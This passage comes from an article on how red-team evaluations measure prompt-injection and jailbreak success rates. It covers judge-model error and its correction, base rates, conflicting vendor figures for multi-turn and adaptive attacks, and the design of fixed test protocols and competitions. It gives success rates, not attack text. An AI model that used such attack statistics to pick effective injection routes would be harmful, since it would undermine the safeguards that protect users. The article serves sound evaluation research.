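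The attack success rate also depends on which goals are tested. That study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break the developer's rules for only one in ten of the requests about political activities, so a model that answers the others may be following its rules.

Then someone has to decide whether an attack succeeded. Testers often leave this to another language model, the judge. The judge is a classifier, so the ordinary metrics return at this point. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

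measured rate = recall × α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. The judge has 76% recall and a 16% false positive rate on the first system, and 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate on the second. The measured rates are therefore 46% and 60%, which makes the second system look less safe even though the true rates are equal.

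When a model is robust, even a good judge can greatly overstate the attack success rate. If attacks succeed 0.2% of the time and the judge has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the measured rate is about 1.2%. That is six times too high, and only about one in six reported successes is real. Intrusion detection has the same base-rate problem. A programmed check of whether the agent took the action, such as sending an email, avoids much of this error, which is one advantage of testing actions instead of text.

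The attack success rate can also vary widely within one dataset, depending on which attempts testers count. The competition recorded 8,648 successful attacks, which is 3.2% of all 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging.

Published figures for current models have all these problems. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In Anthropic's comparison, the figure for the same model was 20.0% after 15 attempts. Both figures may be right, since they come from different attacks and count different things. The two sources also rank the models differently. Sol did slightly worse than the other two GPT-5.6 variants, Terra and Luna, in OpenAI's tests, but was more robust than them in Anthropic's comparison.

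Results for a single model vary in the same way. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed on 0.5% of attempts in the benchmark above, but an attacking program that adapts to its target succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes another reversal. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 than against Claude Opus 4.6 when limited to one message (2.7% vs. 3.6%), but more often when the attacker could continue the conversation (24.7% vs. 16.2%).

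### What a fixed protocol repairs

One reply is that testers can agree on the goals, the judge and the number of attempts, and some jailbreak benchmarks already fix much of this. It would have prevented the comparison of 392 responses with one. Chouldechova and colleagues think such agreements help but aren't enough, because a shared judge can still make more mistakes about one model than another. They want testers to measure the judge's errors separately for each model and correct for them. Rearranging the formula gives

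α = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For their two systems this is (46% − 16%) / 60% and (60% − 30%) / 60%, which both come to the true 50%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the criticism but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are nearly worthless. If testers follow a fixed procedure, they can calculate what a result supports. A model that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing all of 299 independent trials, so passing them all is reasonable evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%. For failures that happen once in a million trials, a test of this kind would have to be too large to be practical.

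Kaur also objects to judging a test by its attack success rate. Suppose a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a new model, that failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. A team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones has the same success rate against unsafe models, but its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

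A protocol that also fixed the text of the attacks would bring back the problem CAISI found in its first tests, where known attacks succeeded 11% of the time and new ones 81%. Testers can instead fix the attackers' conditions, such as their time, access and number of attempts, and let them write new attacks. Gray Swan's competition comes close. All participants faced the same scenarios and judges, the organizers hid the models' names, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. However, participants could spend as much effort on each model as they liked.

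Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, with CAISI, its British counterpart and several leading developers as partners, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The plan was to design new scenarios for each round, which keeps developers from training on the old ones but makes rounds hard to compare. If the attack success rate for a developer's model falls between rounds, the model may have improved or the scenarios may have become harder for attackers. The organizers could tell which happened by entering an unchanged older model in every round.
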